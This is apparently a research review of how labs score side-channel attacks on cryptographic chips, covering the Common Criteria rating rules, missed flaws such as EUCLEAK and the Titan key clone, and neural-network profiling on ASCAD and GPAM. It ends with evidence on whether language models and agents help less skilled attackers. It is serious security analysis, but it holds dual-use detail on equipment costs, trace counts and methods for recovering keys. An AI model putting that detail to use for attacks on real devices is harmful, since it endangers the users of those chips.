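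Ready-made software still leaves the work of tuning a network's settings, which Picek calls "extremely important" and says becomes more complex with more complex networks. If a lab has to adapt its own analysis software to a particular product, ENISA tells it to score that effort separately, under time, expertise and any other factors involved. This adaptation may require most of the remaining skill, so a study of the skill barrier would need the lab's notes on it as well as the final points.

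### When a network finds nothing

Labs score only attacks that work. If an evaluator trains a neural network badly and fails to recover the key, the lab doesn't score the attempt, and the chip may look secure.

BSI has written a guideline on this kind of testing, *Guidelines for Evaluating Machine-Learning based Side-Channel Attack Resistance*. BSI's *Side-Channel Resistance* page lists it as part of AIS 46, the German scheme's guidance on evaluating cryptography. BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)* page links AIS 46 to the guides on RSA and elliptic curves but omits the one on machine learning, perhaps because nobody has updated the list. BSI says the new guideline will serve as a basis for future evaluations.

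The companion guide on elliptic curves, a family of public-key methods, shows what BSI expects of evaluators in general. Kasper, Petri and colleagues wrote it for products that must resist attackers of high potential. They set minimum requirements, and evaluators must also test beyond the attacks described and keep their own knowledge up to date. A lab therefore could not defend a weak machine-learning test by showing that it had completed every item in the guide.

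BSI advises that machine learning generally works best when combined with expert knowledge of where a product is likely to leak. In 2018 its team won two categories of an international side-channel contest by combining a neural network with a conventional logic solver. The team adapted the network for the 2020 contest, which targeted a different, specially protected cipher, and took all the prizes awarded. Because experts used the network in both contests, the results do not show how well a beginner would have done with it.

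Expert knowledge also helps evaluators avoid mistaking an insecure chip for a secure one. *How to Fool a Black Box Machine Learning Based Side-Channel Security Evaluation* argues that it is easy to design a chip that misleads an evaluator who relies on machine learning alone into concluding that the key is difficult to recover. Someone who understands the design would conclude from the same number of measurements that the chip is insecure.

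A network can also show no progress shortly before it succeeds. Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025), in *It's Not Just a Phase*, trained networks on public recordings from masked devices. On one set, the network began to extract useful information only after about 15 passes through the training data, so an evaluator who stopped after ten would have seen no sign of a leak. The network improved until about the 40th pass, stalled, and improved again between the 70th and 85th.

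Accuracy can mislead too. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that a network's guesses from noisy traces may be only slightly better than chance. An attacker can combine many such guesses, so a network that looks useless by the usual standards of machine learning may still be enough to recover a key.

According to ENISA, a lab with open samples can measure how much a chip leaks with some of its protections switched off, then with them on, and can sometimes estimate from theory how many traces an attack would need. If the estimate is low and the network still fails, the lab has reason to suspect the network. The lab must also set a limit on time or the number of traces beforehand, so that evaluations can be compared.

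Even when a network recovers the key, the evaluator may not learn which leak it used, and can then tell the developer little beyond pass or fail. Karayalçin and colleagues examined the inner workings of their trained networks and recovered the random numbers that the devices had used for masking. This method could help an evaluator explain a successful attack to the developer, but it would not help with a failed one, because it starts from a network that has already found part of the key.

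### Scoring an attacker who has an AI assistant

ENISA's rules on expertise, equipment and supervised learning don't cover how to score an attacker who has an AI assistant. The age of the rules may partly explain this. ENISA lists two changes in version 2 of its guide: clearer rules on access to the most closely guarded information and a reference to a new document on composite products. Neither concerns machine learning, so the machine-learning passages probably date from the June 2023 version or earlier.

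The expertise rules predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The JHAS document of June 2020, a predecessor of ENISA's guide, already contained the present definitions of "proficient" and "expert" and the instruction to rate attacks as if outsiders carried them out. The February 2024 edition, on which ENISA based version 2, kept the same definitions. The 2020 document also had chapters on side-channel attacks and special samples, so some of the machine-learning wording may go back that far.

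A lab could treat the assistant as equipment, since ENISA's definition of equipment includes software and online services. An ordinary subscription would presumably count as standard equipment, so it would add nothing to the score of an attack that already needs a specialised bench. Any benefit would then appear in the score as less time or less expertise. In the invented example, if the assistant let a proficient attacker do the expert's work, the total would fall from 26 to 23, and the card would drop from the moderate band to enhanced-basic.

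ENISA requires labs to consider a hired operator's skill under expertise, since some laboratory machines are so difficult to use that an attacker may have to hire an operator along with the machine. A lab could also view an AI assistant this way. The attack would then still need an expert and the total would stay at 26, so the score would not show that the assistant had lowered the skill the human attacker needs.

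Treating the assistant as equipment seems closer to the purpose of the score, because expertise earns points for being rare and almost anyone can subscribe to an assistant. The lab would still have to decide whether the person using it was proficient or expert. A proficient attacker needs an available procedure. An assistant might write one for a particular chip within minutes, but it is debatable whether a procedure is "available" before anyone has asked the assistant to write it. Under ENISA's definitions, redesigning the attack to get around a new protection would count as expert work, whether a person or the assistant did it.

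Labs are instructed to rate attacks as if outsiders carried them out, which normally keeps them from rating an attack as easy just because their own staff are practiced at it. With AI assistants, a lab could instead rate an attack as harder than it is for outsiders. Labs hold confidential designs and may forbid staff to share them with an online service, while an outsider can use any assistant on the market. The lab would then have to estimate how well an assisted outsider would do from the work of experts who had no assistant.

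## How reliable are the labs' verdicts?

A lab can miss an attack that works, or find it and misjudge how much effort it takes. Outsiders sometimes discover attacks that labs missed, which provides public evidence of the first kind of error. For example, one flaw went undetected in about 80 evaluations. Much less is known about misjudged effort, which matters more for using the scores to measure skill.

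### Looking for leaks instead of attacking

Common Criteria labs attack the product. The main alternative is to check only whether it leaks. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, takes its side-channel tests from an international standard, ISO/IEC 17825. Azouaoui and colleagues, who examined the 2016 edition, explain that this approach keeps the cost of evaluation as low as possible. For ciphers such as AES, the lab uses a statistical test to look for leaks, without having to attack. For public-key methods such as RSA, the lab still attempts attacks, but only standard ones and within limits on time and the number of traces.

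Moos, Wegener and Moradi, in *DL-LA*, describe the usual statistical test. The lab records the device many times, choosing at random whether to give it the same fixed input or a new random one. It then compares the two groups at each moment of the trace, using Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average signal, s its standard deviation and n its number of traces. If the signal doesn't depend on the input, the averages differ only by chance and t stays near zero. By convention, a t value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. With enough traces, the probability of getting such a value by chance alone at any given moment in a trace is less than 1 in 100,000.

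The result depends heavily on the number of traces. Suppose the averages differ by 0.2 units and the standard deviation is 3 in both groups. With 10,000 traces per group, t is 4.7 and the device fails, but with 5,000 per group, t is 3.3 and it passes. The 2016 standard calls for 10,000 traces at its third security level, but Azouaoui and colleagues point out that it doesn't make clear whether this means each group or both together. The device in this example would fail under the first reading and pass under the second.

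In *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, Waszkiewicz (2026) applied the test to AES on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. With 20,000 traces per configuration, t exceeded the threshold at 84 points in the power traces and 10 in the electromagnetic ones. The implementation therefore failed the standard's criteria, and Waszkiewicz concludes that it remains vulnerable to side-channel analysis.

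Moos and colleagues are more cautious, warning that a detected leak doesn't show whether an attacker could recover the key. The signal might depend only on data the attacker already knows, such as the input message. Even if it does depend on the key, the test involves no attacker, so it doesn't measure how much skill an attack would take. The count would be 84 whether a student following a tutorial could extract the key or only a team of specialists could.

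A device that passes may not be secure either. Azouaoui and colleagues describe AES software that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had protected with masking and by shuffling the order of operations. An initial assessment found no leak in up to 100,000 traces. Bronchain and Standaert later used fewer than 2,000 traces and equipment worth a few thousand euros to narrow the key down to about four billion candidates, few enough for a computer to search. The attack would have been substantially harder if they had not had the source code and known the device's random numbers during profiling.

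Neural networks can also detect leaks. Moos and colleagues trained networks to distinguish traces recorded with one fixed input from traces recorded with another. If a network sorts new traces better than chance, the device leaks. The networks outperformed the t-test and another standard test in all nine case studies. In one, both standard tests missed a leak that a network detected with half the traces. The method requires little expertise because the network learns which moments of the trace to combine. Leaks become easier to detect, but someone still has to work out how to exploit them.

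### Where a lab has to rely on judgment

If a lab's attack is weaker than the best possible attack, the chip looks more secure than it is. Azouaoui and colleagues asked whether an evaluator could show that each step of a side-channel attack was close to the best possible.

| Step | What the evaluator does | How close to the best possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and clean-up | Records traces and reduces noise | Depends on engineering judgment; nobody can prove that a bench is optimal |
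| Detection and mapping | Finds leaks and links them to operations on the chip | Well understood with full access to the design and secrets; otherwise it can be hard |
| Modelling | Learns how the data affect the signal | The main source of uncertainty |
| Extraction | Applies the model to new traces | Close, and easy to automate |
| Simple recovery of the secret | Works out the secret piece by piece | Close |
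| Advanced recovery of the secret | Solves for the whole secret at once | Depends on judgment, though the loss is usually small |

Poor measurements distort results more when a chip uses masking, which splits each secret into pieces. If extra noise doubles the number of traces needed to attack an unprotected chip, it roughly quadruples the number needed with two pieces and multiplies it by about eight with three. A lab with mediocre equipment could therefore greatly overestimate the security of a well-protected chip.

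Machine-learning profiling takes over the modelling step, so a comparison between people with and without AI could easily mislead at that step. If a neural network beats a conventional model, the network may be very good or the conventional model may be poor. Azouaoui and colleagues note that networks also needed more profiling work in the research they reviewed.

They consider Common Criteria evaluations much more rigorous than the FIPS approach, but they doubt that labs can be sure of having tried the best practical attack. No scientific criteria determine which attacks belong on the confidential list, and the best attack might combine methods that aren't on it yet.

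Azouaoui and colleagues prefer to start with the strongest attacker, one who knows the whole design and can set every secret during profiling. The lab would then remove one advantage at a time and work out how much harder the attack becomes. This gives different labs a more stable starting point. Standaert, Malkin and Yung (2022), in *Lessons From the Past, Challenges for the Future*, favour a similar approach because what counts as a practical attack is subjective and changes over time. They say researchers still need to quantify the gap between certification and worst-case attacks.

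The approach assumes a worst-case attacker, who is always an expert, so it measures the chip better than it measures the attacker's skill. A lab could adapt the approach by giving less skilled testers the same advantages and seeing how far they get, but that would be a new kind of evaluation.

### Flaws that got through

The best-documented flaw that the labs missed is EUCLEAK, in the cryptographic library of the chip maker Infineon. The time taken by one step in creating a digital signature depended on secret data. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) demonstrated an attack on this flaw using a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. An attacker with a few minutes of physical access to the device could record enough to work out an account's private key later and make a clone that works for that account.

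Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time the affected chips and library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or 5, along with nearly 30 certificate maintenances.

In a 2025 talk, also titled *EUCLEAK*, Roche listed certification reports that add up to 77 but cover only 18 chips. Labs reuse earlier results when they re-evaluate a product, so an oversight in the first evaluation could carry over into later ones. The 80 evaluations were therefore not 80 separate searches for the flaw, but labs still missed many chances to find it.

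It is unclear whether any lab noticed the varying time and considered it harmless, which would have been an understandable mistake. Roche found the variation in early 2022, but a first attack failed and the project stopped in the summer of 2023. It resumed in 2024 and succeeded that spring. The roughly three person-months that ENISA suggests for testing a new chip might not have been enough to get past the failed attempt.

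Unlike Roche, though, the labs had the source code. Roche learned how the library worked from a smartcard with a similar chip. The card, which ENISA would probably call a sibling product, was cheap and easy to buy, and users could load known keys onto it. The measuring equipment cost about €40,000, and Roche was confident that a version costing about €10,000 would have been enough. Expertise was the scarce resource, and a lab estimating the difficulty in advance would have had to guess how long an expert would persist.

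Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working patch and offered a chip to test it on. Roche declined because checking the fix without the source code would have been difficult, and left the testing to the evaluation lab. According to Roche, Infineon had made no public statement as of March 2025.

BSI, which had certified many of the chips, said German passports and identity cards were safe because they don't combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library, as heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, considered the risk low. It had already moved new devices to its own library, but owners of older ones couldn't update them. BSI also recertified three Infineon security modules for computers with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI (2024) recertified one of them a month after the disclosure, for the fifth time.

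The disclosure also allowed others to check the work. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how hardware specialists at the security company NCC Group set out, on request, to reproduce the attack. Replication by specialists is good evidence that an attack is real, but it doesn't show whether a less skilled person could carry it out with the same instructions.

*A Side Journey to Titan* (Lomne and Roche, 2021), published three years before EUCLEAK, describes the cloning of Google's Titan Security Key, which contains an NXP chip. An attacker needed the device for about ten hours. According to NinjaLab's page about the attack, an unsupervised machine-learning method, which needs no examples with known answers, recovered part of the secret information from the traces. Specialists did the rest of the attack, including the customised mathematics needed to obtain the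 full secret key.

In a talk with the same title, Roche, Lomne and colleagues say the NXP chip family was certified under Common Criteria, most recently in 2015. Chips with the flaw therefore presumably passed at least one evaluation, but the date of the last certificate isn't enough to tell how many. A five-year certificate from 2015 would have expired before the flaw was disclosed, but people were still using the keys. NinjaLab knew of no effect on NXP's two newer chip families.

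Google replied that the attack didn't materially weaken the key's protection against remote attackers, according to PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys*. That is a fair point about a product mainly meant to stop phishing, but AVA_VAN.5 is supposed to cover skilled attackers with physical access to the chip.

Even a perfect side-channel evaluation would have missed ROCA, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2017, because the weakness was in the RSA keys themselves. Infineon's library used a shortcut to generate the keys' prime numbers, which gave the keys a structure that made some of them practical to break. An attacker needed only the public key, not access to the device.

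Roche mentions ROCA as a flaw that independent researchers found despite the labs' thorough evaluations, but doesn't say how many evaluations had missed it. Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* attributes the discovery to "advanced mathematical methods" and stresses that products were affected only under particular conditions. Infineon worked with the researchers, its customers and the German certification body to update the function.

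These cases show that labs miss serious flaws, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many flaws remain undiscovered, and outsiders have limited means of finding them. Svenda (2025), in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis*, says that independent researchers can usually get only smartcards that are one or two generations old, and that academics tend to study devices that are more open. The public record may therefore cover old chips better than the ones labs are certifying now.

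### Would another lab give the same score?

The rating table is meant to make scores comparable, but it leaves much to each lab's judgment, and the labs' benches may also differ in quality.

The obvious check would be to have several labs independently score the same chip, or the same description of an attack, and compare their scores. Azouaoui and colleagues, who include people from chip and card makers as well as universities, give no figures of this kind. Outsiders can't easily produce them because the example ratings are confidential. Without such figures, no one can tell from public evidence how much a score depends on which lab gave it.

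If labs routinely disagreed about whether devising the same attack takes an expert or only a proficient attacker, a 3-point drop in the attack's score after an AI tool arrived could be due to a different lab doing the scoring rather than the tool.

Labs could agree closely and still be wrong, because they discuss the difficulty of attacks with chip makers within JHAS and may give similar scores based on shared assumptions. In dozens of evaluations, labs wrongly judged Infineon's library secure enough. Finding out whether a proficient person can repeat an attack in a day requires having one try it with the script.

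### Secrecy and open testing

There are good reasons to keep ratings confidential. A detailed published example could reveal a chip's weaknesses and what equipment an attacker should buy, while millions of people still carry that chip. It could also expose the developer's trade secrets. But confidentiality also prevents anyone outside the scheme from recalculating a score, comparing labs or checking whether the labs' idea of an expert has changed over the years.

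Azouaoui and colleagues recommend making the test benches and clean-up methods used for measurements as open and reproducible as possible. Labs could then compare the quality of their traces with simple measures such as the signal-to-noise ratio. The standards behind FIPS propose testing a bench on specified target devices, which a lab can do without revealing anything about a customer's product.

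The OPTIMIST workshops promote more open evaluation. The programme for the October 2026 workshop (OPTIMIST, 2026) lists a public set of electromagnetic traces from a new encryption method and a talk on open datasets for testing both cryptographic and AI implementations. Another talk, "Open Samples, Open Findings", covers an evaluation of the security chip TROPIC01. That work concerns fault injection, but side-channel evaluators could publish their results in the same way. The programme also includes a panel on open governance, with speakers from Google and the chip industry.

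Shared traces let different people attempt exactly the same analysis, which makes them useful for comparing skill. But they leave out the work of preparing a device and taking good measurements, so someone who succeeds with a downloaded dataset may still be unable to attack a real chip. Open chips would allow labs to test some of that work too, but attackers could also practise on them.

Certification bodies could also have several labs independently rate the same set of attacks and publish only how often the labs chose the same level of expertise, leaving out the products and attack methods. Researchers would then know whether the ratings are consistent enough to detect a change of one level.

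## How much expert work does machine-learning profiling replace?

In published attacks on cryptographic devices, neural networks now do much of the signal analysis that experts used to do by hand. People still have to obtain the device, measure it and work out why an attack failed. They also have to choose and tune the network, although software can do part of that.

In *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, Gammell and Roy (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on recordings, or traces, of a chip running masked AES. They did not mark which part of each trace was relevant. After at most 3.34 hours of training on one graphics card, the network usually recovered the key from a single trace. Gammell and Roy published their code and the trained networks, so others can repeat the analysis without training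 anything.

### What an expert decides in a classical attack

Picek, Perin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, found 183 papers from the previous six years on side-channel analysis with deep learning, which uses neural networks of several layers. The papers commonly claim two advantages: networks can defeat protected devices, and the traces need little or no preparation. The survey allows a rough comparison with the older template attack:

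| Judgment in a classical profiled attack | What changes with a neural network |
|---|---|
| Obtain a device to learn from | Nothing |
| Decide how, where and when to measure | Little |
| Line up traces that are shifted in time | Some networks tolerate shifts, though lining up the traces can still help |
| Pick out the moments that leak | The network learns to give the other moments little weight |
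| Find and combine the pieces of a masked secret | Networks have learned to do this for simple masking |
| Assume a shape for the noise, usually a bell curve | The network learns it from the traces |
| Choose settings, mainly how many moments to use | There are many more settings to choose |
| Work out why an attack failed | Still necessary, and the network gives few clues |

Machine-learning profiling spares experts the big task of picking out the moments when the device leaks. Picek and colleagues call this probably the most important phase of classical profiling. Even experts seem to have relied partly on habit, since most studies kept 50 points per trace just to make computation fast.

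The survey covers measurement in less detail because the papers it reviews do. Researchers often dismiss measurement as "only" engineering and leave it out of their papers, although it takes knowledge, good equipment and a lot of work. The published record is therefore most detailed on the steps that neural networks have taken over. Even "raw" traces have usually had some preparation, because somebody set the recording to start at the right moment and trimmed it to the part that covers the encryption.

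### ASCAD, then and now

Gammell and Roy's main recordings come from ASCAD, a public database that has been the standard test for this kind of attack since 2018. The recorded device is an 8-bit microcontroller running AES with a single layer of masking. There are two sets of recordings, one with 60,000 traces of 100,000 points each, all using the same key, and another with 300,000 traces of 250,000 points each, mostly using varying keys.

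Most researchers used only a ready-made window of 700 points from the first set or 1,400 from the second, less than 1% of each trace. According to Picek and colleagues, whoever chose these windows knew the random numbers used for masking, which an outside attacker normally wouldn't. The early networks therefore succeeded partly because an expert with an evaluator's privileges had already chosen which points to use.

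With that help, early networks recovered the key within a few hundred traces, and later ones needed fewer. Whole traces were harder to work with. Gammell and Roy's comparison includes an earlier method that shortened the full traces of the first set. With a simple type of network, it needed 2 to 20 traces, depending on the key byte, but with a more elaborate type, even 3,000 were not enough for some bytes. The new transformer needed an average of 1.055 traces for its worst byte.

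It also attacks all 16 bytes of the key at once, whereas many earlier studies attacked only one. Success on one byte says little about the whole key. If Aᵢ is the share of traces from which the network gets byte i right, the share A from which it gets the whole key right lies between these limits:

1 − Σ(1 − Aᵢ) ≤ A ≤ min Aᵢ

If the network gets each of the 16 bytes right 99% of the time, it gets the whole key right between 84% and 99% of the time. The more the errors fall on the same traces, the closer that rate is to 99%.

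In a 2023 survey, Picek and colleagues already called ASCAD relatively easy to break and reported that some of its key bytes leak in ways a masked device shouldn't. They noted that even randomly chosen networks do well on the common public datasets. Most of these datasets come from software with limited protection, and Picek and colleagues warned of a widening gap between them and the products that industry tests.

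Gammell and Roy tested only AES with a single layer of masking, and they say they may have tuned their network more than earlier researchers did. On a third dataset, from a 2018 contest, the leakage model they had used for ASCAD performed poorly, so they switched to another. A beginner applying the published recipe to a new chip would have to collect new traces, retrain the network and recognise when the leakage model needed changing.

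### Letting software choose the network

A network's designer has to choose the number and size of its layers, its learning rate and when to stop training. Picek and colleagues describe designing an efficient network as the hardest and most laborious analytical step in any application of deep learning. This subject is largely new to someone trained in classical side-channel statistics. Overfitting is a typical problem, in which the network learns the quirks of its training traces so closely that it does badly on new ones.

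Researchers have automated much of the search for a good network design. The simplest method, random search, trains many networks with random settings and keeps the best. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next, and according to the survey, it beats random search when there is time for only a few attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards the search program for finding small networks that recover the key.

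In the random and Bayesian searches that Picek and colleagues reviewed, people first decided which settings the software could try, relying on intuition about the dataset and its protections. An automated search can therefore still depend on an expert's judgment.

The survey recommends that researchers report what percentage of the networks they tried broke the target, as well as how well the best one did. The percentage would be more useful for judging how much skill an attack requires. A beginner will probably find a working network if half of all random designs work, but will need good advice or a lot of computing time if only one in a thousand does.

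Attacking standard datasets may already take little skill. In his 2025 lecture, Picek lists simple searches and small networks among the many techniques that work, and he points beginners to a tutorial with code. But a tutorial on a familiar dataset has a known solution, whereas a failed search on a new chip could mean that the search ranges were wrong, the traces were bad or the chip was secure.

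### One model for several targets

Google researchers have tried to make side-channel testing simple enough for ordinary chip engineers. In *GPAM*, a talk about the project, Král, Picod and Bursztein call side-channel attacks "human labor intensive" and say this makes large-scale testing prohibitively expensive. Their solution is a single neural network design that works on several ciphers and protections.

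Picek and colleagues mention a network that others first used on AES and then used to recover a key from an unprotected elliptic-curve signature program with a single trace. Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning*, later wanted their design, GPAM, to work across ciphers on well-protected devices. GPAM takes whole traces. Only eight settings need adjusting for a new target, and software can adjust them.

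GPAM was trained on one chip with a cryptographic accelerator and used to attack another of the same type. The tests covered four versions of ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method. On the three masked versions, GPAM was 72% to 96% accurate at predicting the first four bits of the secret number used to create each signature. A standard mathematical attack then used these predictions to recover the private key from about 8,000 traces.

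GPAM also did well on the second version of ASCAD, which has stronger protection. It needed about 80 traces to recover the AES key, compared with 60 for an earlier attack that relied on heavy preparation of the traces. Tuning GPAM for this target took 29 days of GPU time. Bursztein and colleagues estimate that a rented server with eight GPUs could do the tuning in under four days for less than $2,500, which they consider cheap compared with paying experts to prepare traces and adjust the attack.

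Their estimate covers only the computing. Collecting the ECDSA traces took several weeks to several months per dataset, and the largest dataset filled 3.7 terabytes. Bursztein and colleagues say that general models empower non-experts, such as the engineers who implement a design, but they report no trial in which such engineers used GPAM. Their figures are good evidence that GPAM saves labour, but weaker evidence that someone without side-channel training could run it.

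GPAM also benefits from expert knowledge during training. For masked devices, it learns to predict the random masks along with the secret, and the user can specify how the two are related. With one type of masking, GPAM predicted the first byte correctly about 82% of the time when it also learned to predict the masks, and about 0.4% of the time, no better than chance, when it didn't. It also did no better than chance on the second chip if the attacker had not known the masks during training. With another type of masking, it still predicted the byte correctly 23% of the time without that knowledge, which is enough to recover the key eventually.

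An evaluation lab can often get a sample that reveals its masks, but an outsider may not be able to. GPAM might therefore help a lab's junior staff far more than it helps an equally skilled outside attacker.

Recovering a full key from GPAM's predictions also took judgment. Bursztein and colleagues relied partly on trial and error to find a way to select the most reliable predictions, and they don't claim that this method would work on other targets.

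GPAM found leaks in two protected AES devices from a 2023 contest, but could not recover the full key with the number of traces the best entries had used. Bursztein and colleagues accept that specialists' custom attacks are still stronger, and present general models as a complement to them.

The specialised design may have become less necessary. Gammell and Roy compared their standard transformer with GPAM on a single ASCAD byte, and the transformer was right 99.97% of the time and GPAM 95.94%. Differences in tuning could explain some of that gap, but an attacker can now start from a common type of network that many programmers outside the side-channel field know.

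### Learning on one device and attacking another

Most academic studies train and test on the same device. Picek and colleagues call this unrealistic, because a real attacker learns from one device and attacks another. Chips of the same model differ slightly, as do measuring benches, so a network that has learned the peculiarities of the first device may fail on the second.

The survey cites a 2020 study, led by Shivam Bhasin, in which an attack could look strong in tests on the training device but be much weaker on the target, which an attacker may not expect. Bhasin's team recommended using one device for training, a second for checking the network and a third to attack. The extra device for checking would normally add nothing to an attack's score, but the attacker would have to know that the check was necessary.

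Electromagnetic measurements are harder to transfer because the signal depends on where the probe sits. Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, tried to solve this with more varied training data. Teams in Munich and Zurich each recorded unprotected AES on the same model of microcontroller with their own equipment, without visiting each other's lab. A network trained on traces from many probe positions in one lab could attack traces from the other. The researchers say nobody had shown this before.

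The Zurich team had positioned its probe by eye, using a photo. The method therefore replaces some careful manual work with data, but it needs a lot of data. The Munich training set alone contained 12.8 million traces. If others publish such datasets, an attacker might not need to take the profiling measurements, provided the target is the same model and runs the same program.

Attackers also need to check that microcontrollers sold as the same model really are the same. One of the labs had at first unknowingly used a slightly different version, and Bursztein and colleagues confirmed that the two versions differ. An inexperienced attacker could easily have blamed the neural network and spent weeks retuning it.

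The team also attacked a chip that runs AES in dedicated hardware, where the leakage was much fainter. Training a network to predict the leakage directly was unstable, so they used a network to amplify the signal for correlation power analysis, a classical method. Finding this solution took people who understood both neural networks and classical statistics. The first 3.2 million traces from the second bench were too few to recover the full key, so the team recorded almost 90 million more.

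Other transfers have been easier. Bursztein and colleagues cite a 2019 study of RSA on a certified chip in which a network trained on one device worked well on another. The expertise a transfer requires seems to depend heavily on the target and on how the attacker takes measurements.

### When the recording is the hard part

Most of the cryptographic targets above run little besides the cipher, but a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, runs a full operating system, as do many devices that run AI models. In *Reality Check on Side-Channels*, Bhasin, Boyapally and Jap attacked AES on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 4. Correlation power analysis failed whether or not the AES implementation was masked. A neural network recovered the key, and a random search was enough to find a suitable network.

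So the network succeeded where the classical analysis had failed, and nobody had to design it with particular care. Getting usable traces was much harder. Other programs kept interrupting the encryption, which made its timing vary from trace to trace. The usual statistical test indicated a leak at one measuring position, but the team concluded that this leak didn't come from the AES calculation. A less experienced attacker might have trusted the test and kept measuring in the wrong place.

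Bhasin and colleagues kept only the traces with similar timing, between 8% and 18% of those recorded. They say that the network made preprocessing unnecessary, which is hard to reconcile with first discarding more than four-fifths of the data. They also call their preparation ad hoc and say that no fixed rules exist for it, which makes it hard to write as a procedure that someone less skilled could follow.

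### The least an attacker needs

Most research on profiled attacks assumes an attacker with unlimited training traces and computing power. This suits a designer who wants to know the worst case, but it doesn't show the minimum an attacker would need. With a million traces, even a poor method can succeed, so success alone doesn't show that the method was good.

Picek, Heuser and colleagues, in *Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework*, turn the question around. They fix the number of traces from the target and the number of network settings the attacker may try, H. They then look for the smallest number of training traces, N, that still allows the attack to succeed:

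min {N : ρ(N, hᵢ) < δ for some i ≤ H}

Here hᵢ is the i-th set of settings, and ρ measures how far the attack is from the key. In the experiments, ρ is the average position of the correct value when the attack ranks all 256 possible values of a key byte. The attack succeeds if ρ is below δ = 20. The evaluator keeps adding training traces and trying up to H sets of settings until one works.

On the ASCAD set with varying keys, Picek and colleagues trained simple networks with 40,000 traces. The best of five random networks needed about 3,100 traces from the target, while the best of 50 needed about 1,000. An attacker who doesn't know which network to use can therefore compensate by trying more of them, which a computer can do unattended.

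They also gave the attacker carefully designed networks from earlier papers. On the ASCAD set with a fixed key, one of these networks reached the same threshold with a single trace from the target. It did best with 30,000 training traces, and adding more didn't help. The two experiments used different keys and recordings, so the design alone can't explain the difference. But the experiments illustrate two strengths that Picek and colleagues distinguish, knowing where a device leaks and knowing how to build a network. Both attackers had the leak locations, since they used the ready-made ASCAD windows, but only the second also had the network-building knowledge.

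The framework is relevant to evaluation labs because collecting traces and tuning networks take time, which labs score. It also addresses the right kind of question for a skill test, because the skill barrier is the minimum skill an attack requires. Showing that the best researchers need only one trace doesn't establish whether a beginner could succeed with a thousand.

However, the framework finds the minimum number of traces and attempts, and neither measures skill. An expert and a beginner can start the same automated search and get the same counts. The counts also leave out the work of the experts who chose the ASCAD windows and of those whose earlier papers supplied the range of settings to search.

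None of the attack studies described here compared people with different levels of skill. The researchers ran the attacks themselves and counted traces, hours of training or dollars.

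## Do language models help less skilled people carry out side-channel analysis?

Language models probably help less skilled people with some of the work, but no published trial appears to have tested people with little training attacking hardware with and without a model. Most of the evidence is about the models themselves. The best models answer most written questions about side channels correctly, and agents with the right tools can analyse recorded traces from a single instruction.

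Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model knows about side-channel analysis, that a model or agent can do the analysis itself, and that a less skilled person does better with the model than without it. A model may know a great deal and still be little use to a beginner who can't tell which of its answers are wrong. But a model might also help a beginner by writing the one piece of code they were stuck on, even if it couldn't carry out an attack alone.

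### What models know

*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of knowledge. Experts wrote 380 questions and tasks about attacking and protecting cryptography on small connected devices, 80 of them on side channels. Eleven models answered them all without tools.

| Type of task | Number | Best model's score | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 209 | 98.6% | 93.3% |
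| Writing code that must pass tests | 41 | 95.1% | 74.5% |
| Diagnosing an engineering problem | 63 | 88.4% | 70.6% |
| Judging a security claim and explaining why | 67 | 58.8% | 47.2% |

In the judgment tasks, a model answers whether a statement is true and explains why. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct answer earns marks only for its explanation. The models answered correctly 88.5% of the time, but the explanations for those correct answers earned only 53.4% of the marks, so the average score was about 47%.

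This weakness would probably hurt beginners more than experts, who may need only the right answer and can work out the reasons themselves. Beginners depend on the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer, or to notice that it doesn't apply to the chip they are working on.

On side channels, the top four models scored between 83.5% and 85.5%, with each type of task counting equally. Across all the engineering problems, the five leading models earned 87.3% of the marks for explaining how something works, but 75.1% for troubleshooting, which meant finding the likely cause of a problem and a way to check it. A beginner would most need an assistant's help with troubleshooting, because machine-learning profiling still leaves people to work out why an attack failed.

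The scores are rising quickly. All six models released in 2026 beat the five older ones. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored 25 points higher on diagnosis and 39 points higher on code than a model the same company released 14 months earlier, though it is much larger. The 11 models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026, so the best scores in the table are probably out of date. The questions supply any measurements the model needs, so they don't test the bench work.

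An older benchmark, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025), is less relevant than its title suggests, because it tested whether seven models could decrypt messages without any physical traces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted 98% of the messages in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and almost none of those in AES. Experts couldn't have read the AES messages without the key either, so the results only show what language models could do with simple ciphers at the time.

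### What agents can do by themselves

An agent can run programs and react to the results as well as answer questions. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system called SCAgent to look for side channels in the iPhone's operating system. These channels are values and delays that an ordinary app can read without asking the user for permission. They can reveal which app or website the user has open.

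SCAgent found 39 previously unreported ways to take such measurements, spread across 24 system interfaces. It then identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy, 4 percentage points better than the best earlier method. When the researchers excluded every channel known from earlier iPhone studies, accuracy was still 95.0%, so the new channels were useful on their own. In a much smaller test on a newer version of the operating system, accuracy was 82.0%.

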